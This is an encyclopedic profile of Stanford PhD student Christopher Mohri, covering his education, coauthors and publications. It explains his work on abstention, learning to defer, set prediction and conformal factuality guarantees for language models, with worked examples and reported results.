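# Christopher Mohri: education, collaborations and research on reliable machine predictions

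## Education, affiliations and publication list

Christopher Mohri is a PhD student in computer science at Stanford University who works on the reliability of machine predictions. Most of Mohri's papers start from the problem that a model has to respond to an input but may well be wrong. The model could decline to answer, pass the input to a better judge, or give several possible answers instead of one. Each option requires deciding when to use it, and users would like a guarantee about how often the result will be right. The publications run from a 2018 preprint on stock trading to a December 2025 preprint on language model reasoning.

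Mohri's affiliation with Stanford is well supported. John Duchi, an associate professor of statistics and electrical engineering at Stanford, listed Mohri as a current computer science PhD student in his group in May 2026 (Duchi, *Students and Postdoctoral Researchers*). *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) gives Stanford's Department of Computer Science as the address for both Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, an assistant professor there and a former postdoctoral researcher of Duchi's. Google appears as an affiliation once, in *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues, 2025), which lists Mohri under both Stanford and Google and notes that the work dates from Mohri's time at Google.

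A plausible starting year for Mohri's PhD is 2024. Duchi (2025), in a CV updated that July, lists "Chris Mohri" among supervised students with the dates "2024–current". Those dates may cover only the years of supervision, since the same CV gives one former student's doctorate as 2019 to 2022, which is short for an American PhD. A paper for a July 2024 conference, held before that autumn's academic year began, also gives a Stanford address for Mohri, but the address doesn't show what role Mohri had there. No reliable source gives an undergraduate degree, an exact start date for the PhD or a second formal adviser.

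The one document on Mohri's earlier schooling is a 2018 preprint, *Online Learning Algorithms for Statistical Arbitrage*, which lists its author's affiliation as Hunter College High School in New York. CSAuthors, a bibliographic index of computer science, connects the preprint to the Stanford papers by filing them all under *Christopher Mohri*. Such indexes sometimes merge people who share a name, but nothing in the record points to a second Christopher Mohri.

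The preprint is about statistical arbitrage, which means trading on the expectation that a price that has moved away from its historical pattern will return to it. A typical rule buys a stock when its price falls 1.25 standard deviations below its mean and closes the position when the price is back within half a standard deviation. Mohri proposed treating many such rules, each with its own pair of thresholds, as "experts" in an online learning algorithm, which updates after every round and requires no assumptions about how the data arise. The algorithm is randomized weighted majority, published by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth in 1994. It gives every rule a weight and reduces that weight by a fixed factor each time the rule is wrong. With $N$ rules and $T$ rounds, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best single rule by at most $2\sqrt{T\log N}$. For 100 rules and 10,000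 rounds, the bound is about 429 extra mistakes, or roughly 0.04 per round.

Mohri ran no experiments. The bound also compares the algorithm only with the rules in the pool, so if every rule trades badly, the algorithm may trade badly too and still satisfy the bound.

### Other researchers named Mohri

Mehryar Mohri is a different researcher from Christopher Mohri and has been established for much longer. He is a professor of computer science, according to NYU's *Faculty Profile*, and leads the Learning Theory Team at Google Research, according to Google Research's *Mehryar Mohri* page. CSAuthors gives his NYU affiliation as the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences and lists at least 277 papers under *Mehryar Mohri* between 1994 and 2025. The two researchers coauthored a 2023 paper about deferral and a 2024 paper about prediction sets. Mehryar Mohri's NYU-hosted publication list gives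 both full names for the 2024 paper.

In citations that give only surnames, "Mohri" can mean either Christopher Mohri or Mehryar Mohri. When Mohri and Hashimoto cite "Mohri et al., 2023" for work on abstention, they mean a preprint with Christopher Mohri as first author. "Mao, Mohri, and Zhong", in an abstract on Mehryar Mohri's Google Research page, refers to Mehryar Mohri. Anqi Mao and Yutao Zhong have written with both, so their names don't show which Mohri is meant.

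An initial doesn't always identify the author either. "C. Mohri" is Christopher in Duchi's CV, but it can also stand for Clara Mohri, a Harvard PhD student whose web page lists Sham Kakade as adviser. The paper most likely to be misattributed is *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), which is about training a deferral rule while consulting only some of the experts on each training example. Christopher Mohri's 2023 paper is also about deferral with multiple experts, and Mehryar Mohri is an author of both. CSAuthors lists the 2025 paper under Clara Mohri but not under Christopher.

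### Publications

CSAuthors had nine entries for Christopher Mohri in May 2026, covering eight distinct works because the abstention paper appears as both a 2023 preprint and a 2024 conference paper. ML Anthology's page *Mohri, Christopher* had seven entries in July 2026. It also counts one work twice, as a 2022 workshop paper and a 2023 conference paper, and omits the first and last items in the table below, both preprints. Neither index had a 2026 publication at those dates, but one may have appeared later.

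The abbreviations stand for machine learning conferences: AISTATS (Artificial Intelligence and Statistics), ICLR (Learning Representations), ICML (Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems).

| Year | Title | Venue | Coauthors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Online Learning Algorithms for Statistical Arbitrage* | Preprint | None |
| 2023 | *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems* | AISTATS (NeurIPS workshop, 2022) | Pranjal Awasthi, Corinna Cortes |
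| 2023 | *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* | NeurIPS | Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri, Yutao Zhong |
| 2024 | *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* | ICLR (preprint, 2023) | Daniel Andor, Eunsol Choi, Michael Collins, Anqi Mao, Yutao Zhong |
| 2024 | *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* | ICML | Tatsunori Hashimoto |
| 2024 | *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification* | NeurIPS | Corinna Cortes, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri, Yutao Zhong |
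| 2025 | *Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization* | ICML | Felipe Areces, Tatsunori Hashimoto, John Duchi |
| 2025 | *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* | Preprint | MohammadHossein Bateni, Vincent Cohen-Addad, Yuzhou Gu, Silvio Lattanzi, Simon Meierhans |

The drift, deferral and set prediction papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate Mohri's role. Mohri is listed first, out of alphabetical order, on the ICLR paper and the paper with Hashimoto, which in machine learning usually marks the lead author.

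### Abstention, prediction sets and conformal prediction

A made-up example can illustrate most of the terms in these titles. Suppose a phone app uses a classifier to identify fifty species of mushroom from photographs. For one photograph, the classifier gives probability 0.48 to chanterelle, 0.31 to false chanterelle and 0.13 to jack-o'-lantern, which is poisonous. The remaining 0.08 is divided among the other forty-seven species. An ordinary classifier would answer "chanterelle", even though it assigns a probability of 0.52 to that answer being wrong.

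*Abstention*, which many papers call rejection, lets a classifier give no answer, usually for a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for declining. Answering "chanterelle" then has an expected penalty of 0.52, so the app should decline. With these penalties, it should answer only when its top probability is above 0.7. This rule is only as good as the probabilities, and a classifier can give a wrong answer a high probability, so much of the research on abstention is about learning when to decline without simply trusting the model's confidence.

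The share of photographs that the app does answer is its *acceptance rate*. An error rate means little without it, because an app that declines everything never makes a mistake. (Mohri's abstention paper calls this share "coverage", a word with a quite different meaning for prediction sets.)

Declining leaves the user without an answer. Under *deferral*, the app instead passes the photograph to a human mycologist or a larger, slower model. The penalty for not answering then depends on what the expert charges and how often that expert is wrong about this kind of mushroom, rather than being fixed. If several experts are available, the app must also choose among them.

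The app could instead give a *prediction set* that names all three candidates. This may be the most useful response for someone foraging, since one of the three species is poisonous. The *coverage* of a prediction set is the probability that it contains the true answer. High coverage alone is easy to get, because a list of all fifty species always contains the right one. It is harder to keep the sets small while holding coverage at a chosen level, such as 80%.

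An obvious method is to add species from most to least probable until the total passes 0.8. For this photograph, chanterelle and false chanterelle reach only 0.79, so the set also includes jack-o'-lantern. But again, the guarantee holds only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. *Conformal prediction* removes that condition by using labelled examples, the *calibration data*, to measure how large the classifier's errors tend to be and adjust the size of the sets accordingly.

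Suppose the calibration data are nine photographs labelled by an expert. For each one, the app's developers compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true species, so worse predictions get higher scores. The nine scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.58, 0.88 and 0.96. For 80% coverage, the developers use the eighth score, 0.88, as their threshold. The app then lists every species whose score would be at most 0.88, meaning a probability of at least 0.12. It lists three species for the doubtful photograph, but only one for a clear photograph where a single species has a probability of 0.95.

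In general, with $n$ calibration examples and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. Here $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score.

Suppose the score of a tenth photograph, whose true species the app has not been told, is ranked among the other nine scores. If the ten examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions (ignoring ties). It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, and whenever it is, the true species is in the set. The argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier, so a poor one has the same coverage but produces longer lists.

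Mohri and Hashimoto build on this standard result and show that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, when the sets only grow as the threshold rises, at most $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$. With 999 calibration photographs instead of nine, the app's coverage would therefore be between 80% and 80.1%. Their theorem also requires $\alpha$ to be at least $\frac{1}{n+1}$, so the highest target the method can handle with nine examples is 90%, and a target of 95% needs at least nineteen.

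This is a *marginal guarantee*, meaning that it holds on average over inputs, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of input. If three quarters of the photographs show common species, on which the app reaches 90% coverage, and one quarter show rare species, on which it reaches 50%, overall coverage is still 80%. The guarantee also averages over possible draws of the calibration photographs, so an unlucky set of nine can leave the app well below its target until somebody recalibrates it.

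Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Developers who calibrate the app on autumn photographs from Europe and release it in Japan in spring have no reason to expect 80%, because the new photographs differ from the old ones. Data that arrive over time, such as prices or weather, raise the same difficulty because earlier and later data aren't interchangeable. The online learning in Mohri's 2018 preprint doesn't rely on this assumption, but its guarantee is only relative to the best rule in the pool.

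## Abstention, deferral and set prediction, 2022 to 2024

### Training on data from earlier periods

In *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems*, Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023) worked out how much weight to give data from each past period when training a model on patterns that change over time. For example, a shop that forecasts its sales every month has plenty of data from past months but only a few days' worth from the current one. Those few days are too little to train a model on, but a model trained on all the data could learn buying habits that have since changed.

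Pranjal Awasthi and Corinna Cortes were at Google Research in New York. The title page lists Mohri at Cornell University but gives no role or degree. Awasthi and colleagues had first presented the work at a 2022 workshop on distribution shifts.

The weights depend on a quantity called *discrepancy*. Each predictor the shop is considering has an average loss on each month's data, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad its predictions are. A past month's discrepancy is the largest amount by which any of these predictors has a higher average loss on the current month than on that past month. If it is small, a predictor that does well on the old data can't do much worse now.

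Suppose example $i$ gets weight $q_i$, the weights add up to 1, and past period $t$ has total weight $\bar q_t$ and discrepancy $d_t$. For weights fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor $h$ under consideration has a current expected loss $L(h)$ of at most

$$\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(h) \;+\; \sum_t \bar q_t\, d_t \;+\; 2\mathfrak{R}_q \;+\; \|q\|_2\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

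The first term is the weighted loss on the training examples, and the second accounts for the error that using old data can add. $\mathfrak{R}_q$ is larger for richer classes of predictors. The last term shrinks as the weight spreads over more examples.

Suppose the shop has 100 current examples and 1,000 old ones with a discrepancy of 0.05, and $\delta$ is 0.05. If it uses only the current examples, the last term is about 0.122. Weighting all 1,100 equally reduces that term to 0.037 and adds 0.045 for discrepancy, for a total of 0.082, so the old data probably help. With a discrepancy of 0.2, the total would be 0.219, and the shop would probably do better to ignore the old data.

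A second theorem covers all choices of weights at once, so an algorithm can learn them from the data. The algorithm alternates between improving the predictor with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the predictor fixed. Compared with training on current data alone, a simplified version reduced squared error by 3% to 6% on four regression datasets and by 60% on a fifth, which concerned gas. An older weighting method reduced error on the gas data by 58%, so most of that gain came from using old data at all. The algorithm was the most accurate method on three of four classification datasets and was less accurate than a time-series model on the fourth. It requires the boundaries between periods as input, so if the data have no natural divisions, someone has to detect them first.

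### Learning when to withhold an answer

In *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2024) studied abstention for models that write text. They left the text generator unchanged and trained a second model, the *rejector*, which takes an input and the generator's output and either releases or withholds the output.

Mohri's affiliation on this paper is Stanford. Daniel Andor and Michael Collins were at Google, Eunsol Choi was at the University of Texas at Austin, and Anqi Mao and Yutao Zhong were at NYU's Courant Institute. Mohri and colleagues thanked Mao and Zhong in the 2023 preprint for help with the theory, and later added them as authors.

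Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri had earlier trained predictors and rejectors together. That requires a way to check the answers of any predictor that might be considered during training. This is easy for a mushroom classifier, because the training data include the correct species. It is much harder for text, because a sentence can be rewritten correctly in many ways and the training data usually contain only one. But if the generator is fixed, its outputs don't change, and people can mark each one right or wrong.

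The labels apply to only one generator, so developers who replace or retrain it have to label new outputs. Kilian Hendrickx and colleagues describe another drawback of training in sequence in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). The predictor can't benefit from knowing which examples the rejector will turn away, so the pair may perform worse than one trained jointly.

Let $a$ be $+1$ if an output is right and $-1$ if it is wrong, and let the rejector release the output when its score $r(x)$ is above zero. The rejection loss is

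$$\ell(r,x,a)=\mathbb{1}[a=-1]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)>0]\;+\;c\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)\le 0],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Releasing a wrong output costs 1, withholding any output costs $c$, and releasing a correct one costs nothing. (The preprint has a misprint where it first defines this loss, $a\neq-1$ in place of $a=-1$, which would penalize correct outputs. Its equation 4 is right.)

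As with the mushroom app, the best rejector releases an output only when the output's chance of being wrong is below $c$. With $c=0.2$, it releases an output with a 10% chance of being wrong and withholds one with a 35% chance.

### Surrogate losses and H-consistency

The rejection loss is hard to minimize directly. It stays flat as $r$ changes and then jumps when $r$ crosses zero, so it gives a training algorithm no hint about which way to adjust the score. Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function chosen so that making it small also makes the real loss small. Mohri and colleagues used

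$$e^{\frac{\alpha}{2}(r(x)-a)}+c\,e^{-\beta r(x)}.$$

The first term grows with $r$ and is $e^{\alpha}$ times larger for a wrong output than for a right one, so minimizing it pushes the scores of wrong outputs down hard. The second term shrinks as $r$ grows, so minimizing it pushes every score up.

The two pushes need to cancel at a score of zero exactly when the chance of error equals $c$. This happens when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ satisfy

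$$\frac{2\beta c}{\alpha}=c\,e^{\alpha/2}+(1-c)\,e^{-\alpha/2}.$$

For $c=0.2$ and $\alpha=2$, $\beta$ has to be about 4.19. The best score then has the correct sign both for an output with a 10% chance of error (about $+0.06$) and for one with a 35% chance (about $-0.07$). If $\beta$ were 1, the best score would be negative even for an output that was certain to be correct, so a perfectly trained rejector would withhold everything.

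What remains is to show that progress on the surrogate carries over to the real loss. An older standard, *Bayes-consistency*, guarantees this only in the limit, and only when training can choose among all possible functions. An *H-consistency bound* applies to a particular class of functions, $H$, and doesn't depend on reaching a limit. Given how far a function's surrogate loss is above the best in the class, the bound caps how far its real loss is above the best. (For restricted classes the bound usually contains a correction, the minimizability gap, which training can't reduce.)

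In the example above, if the surrogate loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, the rejection loss is within about $1.77\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of its minimum. This bound is 0.177 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and 0.018 when $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. Mohri and colleagues proved this for all measurable functions and stated that similar bounds hold for linear functions and for neural networks with one hidden layer. The result is a good reason to use this surrogate and to tie $\beta$ to $\alpha$ in this way. Unlike conformal prediction, it doesn't guarantee that a trained rejector will have any particular error rate.

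### The decontextualization test

The main experiment used *decontextualization*, a task that Choi, Collins and others introduced in 2021. The model edits a sentence from a passage so that it makes sense on its own and keeps its meaning, for example by replacing "she" with a name. A wrong edit can change the author's meaning, so it is sensible to withhold doubtful edits.

The researchers themselves labelled 2,000 edits of Wikipedia sentences generated by mT5 XXL, a language model from 2020. Some edits took several minutes to label. They judged 1,019 correct and 220 wrong. The other 761 were correct only if one trusted information from the page's title, such as a first name that appeared nowhere in the paragraph. The researchers counted these as correct, which put the generator's error rate at 11%; counting them as wrong would have made it 49%. Trusting the title is reasonable for Wikipedia,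 but they acknowledged that it would be less so for novels, where a title gives little information about a paragraph deep inside a chapter.

A perfect rejector would accept all of the correct edits, which are 89% of the total, plus as many wrong ones as the target error rate allows, so the highest possible acceptance rate at an error rate $e$ is $0.89/(1-e)$. The table compares this limit with the results for five values of $c$, each of which required training a separate rejector.

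| Cost $c$ | Error rate of released edits | Acceptance rate | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.2% | 91.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.07 | 5.5% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.05 | 5.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.03 | 3.1% | 62.1% | 91.8% |
| 0.02 | 1.7% | 44.8% | 90.5% |

In the paper's main result, the rejector trained with the new loss halved the error rate while accepting 90.6% of inputs, compared with 64.4% for the closest baseline and a limit of 93.6%. The baseline applied a threshold to the score of a classifier trained on the same labels with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

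The text pairs the 90.6% acceptance rate with an error rate of 5.1%, but the paper's own results give 5.5% for that rejector. At 5.1%, the acceptance rate was 88.1%, which is still 24 points above the baseline but nearly 6 below the limit. The advantage over cross-entropy hardly changes. More importantly, for users who need an error rate of 2% or 3%, the rejector withheld far more correct edits than it had to, as the last two rows of the table show.

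Mohri and colleagues also tested the loss on two sets of small images, where it again improved on the baselines, though they described this task as much easier. Their rejector withholds entire outputs, whereas Mohri's 2024 method with Hashimoto removes individual claims.

### Routing inputs to experts

Withholding an answer makes less sense when a better model is available. In *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (NeurIPS 2023), Mao, Christopher Mohri, Mehryar Mohri and Zhong studied deferral to several experts. Mao and Zhong were at the Courant Institute, Christopher Mohri was at Stanford, and Mehryar Mohri, an NYU professor, listed both Google Research and Courant. Christopher Mohri therefore had a Stanford affiliation before the 2024 date in Duchi's CV.

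Much of the earlier work on deferral trained the predictor and the deferral rule together. Mao and colleagues objected that the predictor is often an existing large language model, which could take weeks or months to retrain. Their method leaves the predictor unchanged and trains only a router, which sends each input either to the predictor or to one of several experts.

If the predictor handles an input itself, the loss is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the router sends the input to expert $j$, the loss is typically a fee $\beta_j$ for using the expert, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. Suppose that, for some kind of input, the predictor is right 60% of the time, expert A 80% and expert B 95%, and that the fee is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. The expected losses are 0.40 for the predictor, 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B, so the router should choose A even though B is more accurate. If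 B's fee fell to 0.2, its expected loss would be 0.25 and the router should switch to B.

The router has to learn these averages from examples. Mao and colleagues treated the predictor and the experts as classes in a classification problem. For each training example, they counted every option as a correct class, weighted by one minus its cost. For instance, if the predictor is wrong and both experts are right, the weights are 0 for the predictor, 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. They could then train the router with a standard loss such as cross-entropy.

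The method has an H-consistency bound that combines the errors of the two stages. The bound needed a new proof because existing proofs require that training can change every score, and here the predictor's score is fixed. The paper also shows that if some predictor and router in the class together achieve zero loss, training will find such a pair. That result covers only constant costs, which do not depend on whether the expert makes a mistake.

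The experiments were small. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, a tiny image classifier alone was right 70.6% of the time. When it could consult one, two or three larger expert networks without penalty, accuracy rose to 72.6%, 75.8% and 77.7%. With penalties of 0.30 to 0.34 for consulting them, three experts raised it only to 72.4%, as one would expect with penalties that high. On photographs of house numbers, three experts consulted without penalty raised accuracy from 91.1% to 93.3%.

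Mao and colleagues knew of no established baseline for this setting and compared the router only with the predictor alone. The results table omits the experts' accuracies, so readers can't tell from it whether routing is more accurate than sending every input to the largest network, an obvious alternative when consulting experts carries no penalty. The method also requires someone to set the penalties for consulting experts. Mao and colleagues acknowledged that in practice this usually means trying several values, and left a more principled approach to future work.

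Others have since built on the paper. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), by Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Zhong, gives new two-stage losses with stronger guarantees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites extensions to multiple tasks, adversarial inputs, changing time series and consulting several experts at once.

### Choosing how many answers to give

The same way of training works when the options are answer lists of different lengths. A *top-k classifier* returns its $k$ most probable answers, usually with the same $k$ for every input. This wastes space on easy inputs and may leave out the right answer on hard ones. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification*, trained a second model to choose $k$ separately for each input. ("Cardinality" is the number of answers in the set.)

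Four of the five authors had also written the deferral paper, and their affiliations were unchanged. The fifth was Cortes, still at Google Research. Part of the work predates Christopher Mohri's involvement. In *Top-k Classification and Cardinality-Aware Prediction* (2024), Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Zhong had already proposed losses that balance accuracy against set size.

The loss for a set of size $k$ is 1 if the set misses the true answer, plus a charge of $\lambda\log k$ for its size. A larger $\lambda$ favours shorter lists. Take the doubtful mushroom photograph from earlier, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.13 for the top three species, and suppose that the fourth has 0.01 and the next four have 0.02 between them. If these probabilities are accurate, the expected losses are:

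| Set size | Chance of missing the species | Loss with $\lambda=0.1$ | Loss with $\lambda=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

With $\lambda=0.1$, the best set contains four species, including the poisonous jack-o'-lantern. With $\lambda=0.3$, it contains two and excludes the jack-o'-lantern. For a clear photograph whose top species has a probability of 0.95, the best set contains only that species at either value of $\lambda$.

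The classifier's probabilities may be wrong, so the method calculates these losses from labelled examples, by checking whether each size of set would have contained the true answer. It then trains the second model to predict the size with the lowest loss. As with the router, each option's weight is one minus its loss, and an H-consistency bound links the surrogate to the real loss. Cortes and colleagues also proved such bounds for top-k classifiers trained with cross-entropy. If the cross-entropy loss is within a small $\epsilon$ of its minimum, and the hypothesis class contains a good enough function, top-k error is within about $k\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ of the best possible. This supports training the underlying classifier in the usual way, although the guarantee weakens as $k$ grows.

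They tested the method on four image datasets, allowing sets of one, two, four or eight answers. On three of them, including CIFAR-10, it reached 98% coverage with sets about half as large on average as those of a fixed top-k classifier. On ImageNet, which has many more categories, it reached 95% coverage with sets about two-thirds as large. Penalizing set size by $k$ instead of $\log k$ made almost no difference.

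A fixed $k$ is a fairly weak baseline, since conformal prediction also varies the size of its sets, as the cardinality-aware method does. Cortes and colleagues reported early experiments in which their method could outperform conformal prediction when there were enough training examples. Unlike conformal prediction, the cardinality-aware method has no coverage guarantee, so a developer who needs 95% coverage has to adjust $\lambda$ and check the result on held-out data.

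## Conformal factuality with Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024

In February 2024, Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto released a preprint on deleting doubtful claims from a language model's answer until the rest is correct with a chosen probability. They called this method *conformal factuality* and published the final version at ICML that July. Unlike Mohri's earlier rejector, which had no guaranteed error rate, it lets the user set one in advance.

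Hashimoto belongs to Stanford's statistical machine learning and natural language processing groups and has a PhD from MIT, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tatsunori B. Hashimoto* page. On Stanford HAI's *tatsunori hashimoto* page, he describes using statistics to make machine learning systems more robust and trustworthy, with particular attention to their worst-case performance. Mohri and Hashimoto thanked John Duchi, who later wrote a paper with both of them, for discussions.

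Mohri and Hashimoto argued that improving a language model's average accuracy isn't enough to make it safe to use in fields such as medicine, law and robotics. They said its outputs must be correct with at least some known probability, which the user should be able to specify.

### Correctness as coverage

Conformal prediction suits a mushroom classifier because the app can check all fifty species one at a time. Nobody can list every possible sentence, and a prediction set of thousands of sentences would be useless to a reader. Earlier researchers avoided the problem by building sets of single tokens (words or parts of words) or by using only multiple-choice questions. But a guarantee about each token is not a guarantee about the whole answer.

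Mohri and Hashimoto's solution was to let a single answer stand for a set. One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For any answer $y$, they considered the set of all statements that entail it:

$$E(y)=\{y' : y' \Rightarrow y\}.$$

Their example is the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born, with the reference answer "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". If a model answers "Kentucky", the set of statements that entail its answer includes "Louisville, Kentucky", "Hodgenville, Kentucky" and the full reference answer. The model is right because the set contains the reference answer. "Louisville, Kentucky" would be a wrong answer because the reference answer does not entail it.

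An answer is therefore correct exactly when its set contains the reference answer, so the probability that the answer is correct equals the coverage of the set. Conformal prediction can guarantee this coverage, and thus the probability of correctness, without anyone having to write out the set.

Vaguer answers have larger sets, since more statements entail "the United States" than "Kentucky". Making an answer less specific is therefore like adding species to the mushroom app's list. Every statement entails an empty answer, so an empty answer always counts as correct. This allows the method to reach any target, but counting empty answers as correct is also its main weakness.

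### The algorithm and its guarantee

The simplest way to make a long answer less specific is to delete parts of it. A language model first splits the answer into separate claims. A scoring function gives each claim a number, which should be higher the more likely the claim is to be true. The algorithm deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and a language model merges the rest into readable text.

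Another of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples is a short biography that wrongly gives Lincoln's birthplace as Idaho, correctly calls him the 16th president and adds what he was best known for. If these claims score 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80, a threshold of 0.3 keeps the error. Any threshold above 0.40 removes it, and one above 0.95 removes every claim, leaving an empty output that also counts as correct. The lowest safe threshold for this biography is therefore just above 0.40.

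For a new answer, nobody has marked which claims are false, so the algorithm has to choose a threshold from calibration data. People label the claims in $n$ example answers. For each example $i$, the algorithm finds the lowest threshold from which all stricter thresholds are safe:

$$r_i=\inf\{t : y_i^* \Rightarrow F_j(x_i)\ \text{for all } j\ge t\}.$$

Here $F_j(x_i)$ is the answer to input $x_i$ after filtering at threshold $j$, and $y_i^*$ is the reference answer. The algorithm then picks one of these values as the threshold for all future answers, using the same formula as the mushroom app. With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, it picks the 90th smallest.

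Mohri and Hashimoto proved that an answer filtered in this way has at least a $1-\alpha$ probability of containing no false claims, which is 90% in this example.

The proof uses the same ranking argument as for the mushroom photographs. If a new answer is exchangeable with the 99 examples, there is at least a 90% chance that its unknown lowest safe threshold is no higher than the 90th smallest of theirs. When that happens, the algorithm's threshold is strict enough for the new answer, so the filtered answer is correct.

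The upper bound, 91% here, applies only if the sets are nested, meaning each stricter threshold gives a set that contains the previous one. Without nesting, an answer might be correct at one threshold and wrong at a stricter one, for instance if a model rewrote the text each time and sometimes introduced a mistake. Some answers could then be correct even though the algorithm's threshold was below their lowest safe value, so correctness could exceed 91%.

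If the merging step neither adds nor drops anything, deleting claims produces nested sets, and people need to label each claim only once instead of checking every shortened version of the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for merging and instructed it to add nothing, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that. They suggested showing users the list of remaining claims next to the merged text.

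They also proved a version for users who can tolerate some errors, which guarantees that a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is true. A stricter threshold can lower this fraction by deleting true claims. If three of four remaining claims are true, deleting a true one lowers the fraction from 75% to 67%. In their experiments, the gains from this relaxation were small.

### Results with GPT-4

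Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, using 50 inputs from each of three datasets. FActScore contains requests for biographies, Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and MATH contains mathematics problems. Each step of a MATH solution counted as a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in labels that crowd workers made for earlier studies. They accepted subjective claims and rejected any they couldn't verify.

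| Dataset | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 30% | 80% | About half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 95% | About a tenth for a 15-point gain |

The headline figures don't perfectly match the detailed results. In the detailed results, the starting point on FActScore is about 25%, and removing a tenth of the claims on MATH raised correctness by about 15 points, so the full 20-point gain presumably required removing more. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its unfiltered accuracy is mostly of historical interest.

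One MATH problem was to evaluate $i^5+i^{-25}+i^{45}$. GPT-4 wrongly simplified $i^{-25}$ to $i$ and answered $3i$. The filter deleted that step and returned $i+i^{-25}+i$, leaving $i^{-25}$ for the reader to work out. When asked for a biography of "John Estes", GPT-4 described four people with that name, and the filtered answer covered only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes.

How much of an answer the filter keeps depends on the scoring function. The one that worked best, *frequency scoring*, had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how often the new answers supported each claim. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would then be as likely to delete true claims as false ones and would have to delete far more claims to reach the same target.

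To check the guarantee, the authors split each dataset in half 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and measured correctness on the other. Average correctness was very close to the target. Single splits varied, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a developer with only 25 calibration examples could end up well below the target. (Some of that variation comes from measuring correctness on only 25 answers.)

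### Uneven reliability across topics

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average, and Mohri and Hashimoto warned that correctness for a particular subject or group of users could differ a lot from the target. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, presented at NeurIPS 2024 by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès of Stanford, showed that this happens in practice.

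They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold for everybody, correctness was substantially lower for people whose pages received few views. Because the available scores were a poor guide to the truth on this task, the researchers counted a biography as acceptable if it had up to three false claims.

They addressed this by letting the threshold depend on the question. A developer chooses groups, such as medical topics or ranges of page views, and the method fits a threshold so that the guarantee holds within each group. If the groups don't overlap, this is much like calibrating each one separately. In the biography test, this brought correctness close to the target regardless of popularity. The method kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

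Cherian and colleagues also objected that the original filter removes too much to be practical. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, reaching 90% meant deleting nearly the whole answer. They proposed two improvements:

- *Conditional boosting* learns how to combine several scoring functions so that more claims survive. On medical questions, with the target still at 90%, it raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.
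- *Level-adaptive conformal prediction* lowers the target for each question until about 70% of the claims can stay, and tells the user the resulting probability. For the shingles answer, the probability was 63% and almost all of the text survived.

Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were correct. Users are better off knowing that an answer has a 63% chance of being correct than assuming 90%, but that still leaves a more than one in three chance of a false claim in advice about a vaccine. Only boosting keeps more text at the same level of reliability, and even then the filter deleted about three fifths of the claims.

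### Judges and calibration data

The theorem works with any judge of entailment, including experts, crowd workers and automatic fact-checkers. It guarantees that this judge would accept the answer, so the judge's systematic mistakes carry over to the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 150 answers by hand, but larger studies have mostly used language models for labelling. In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo compared its own claims with reference answers, many of which had also come from a language model.

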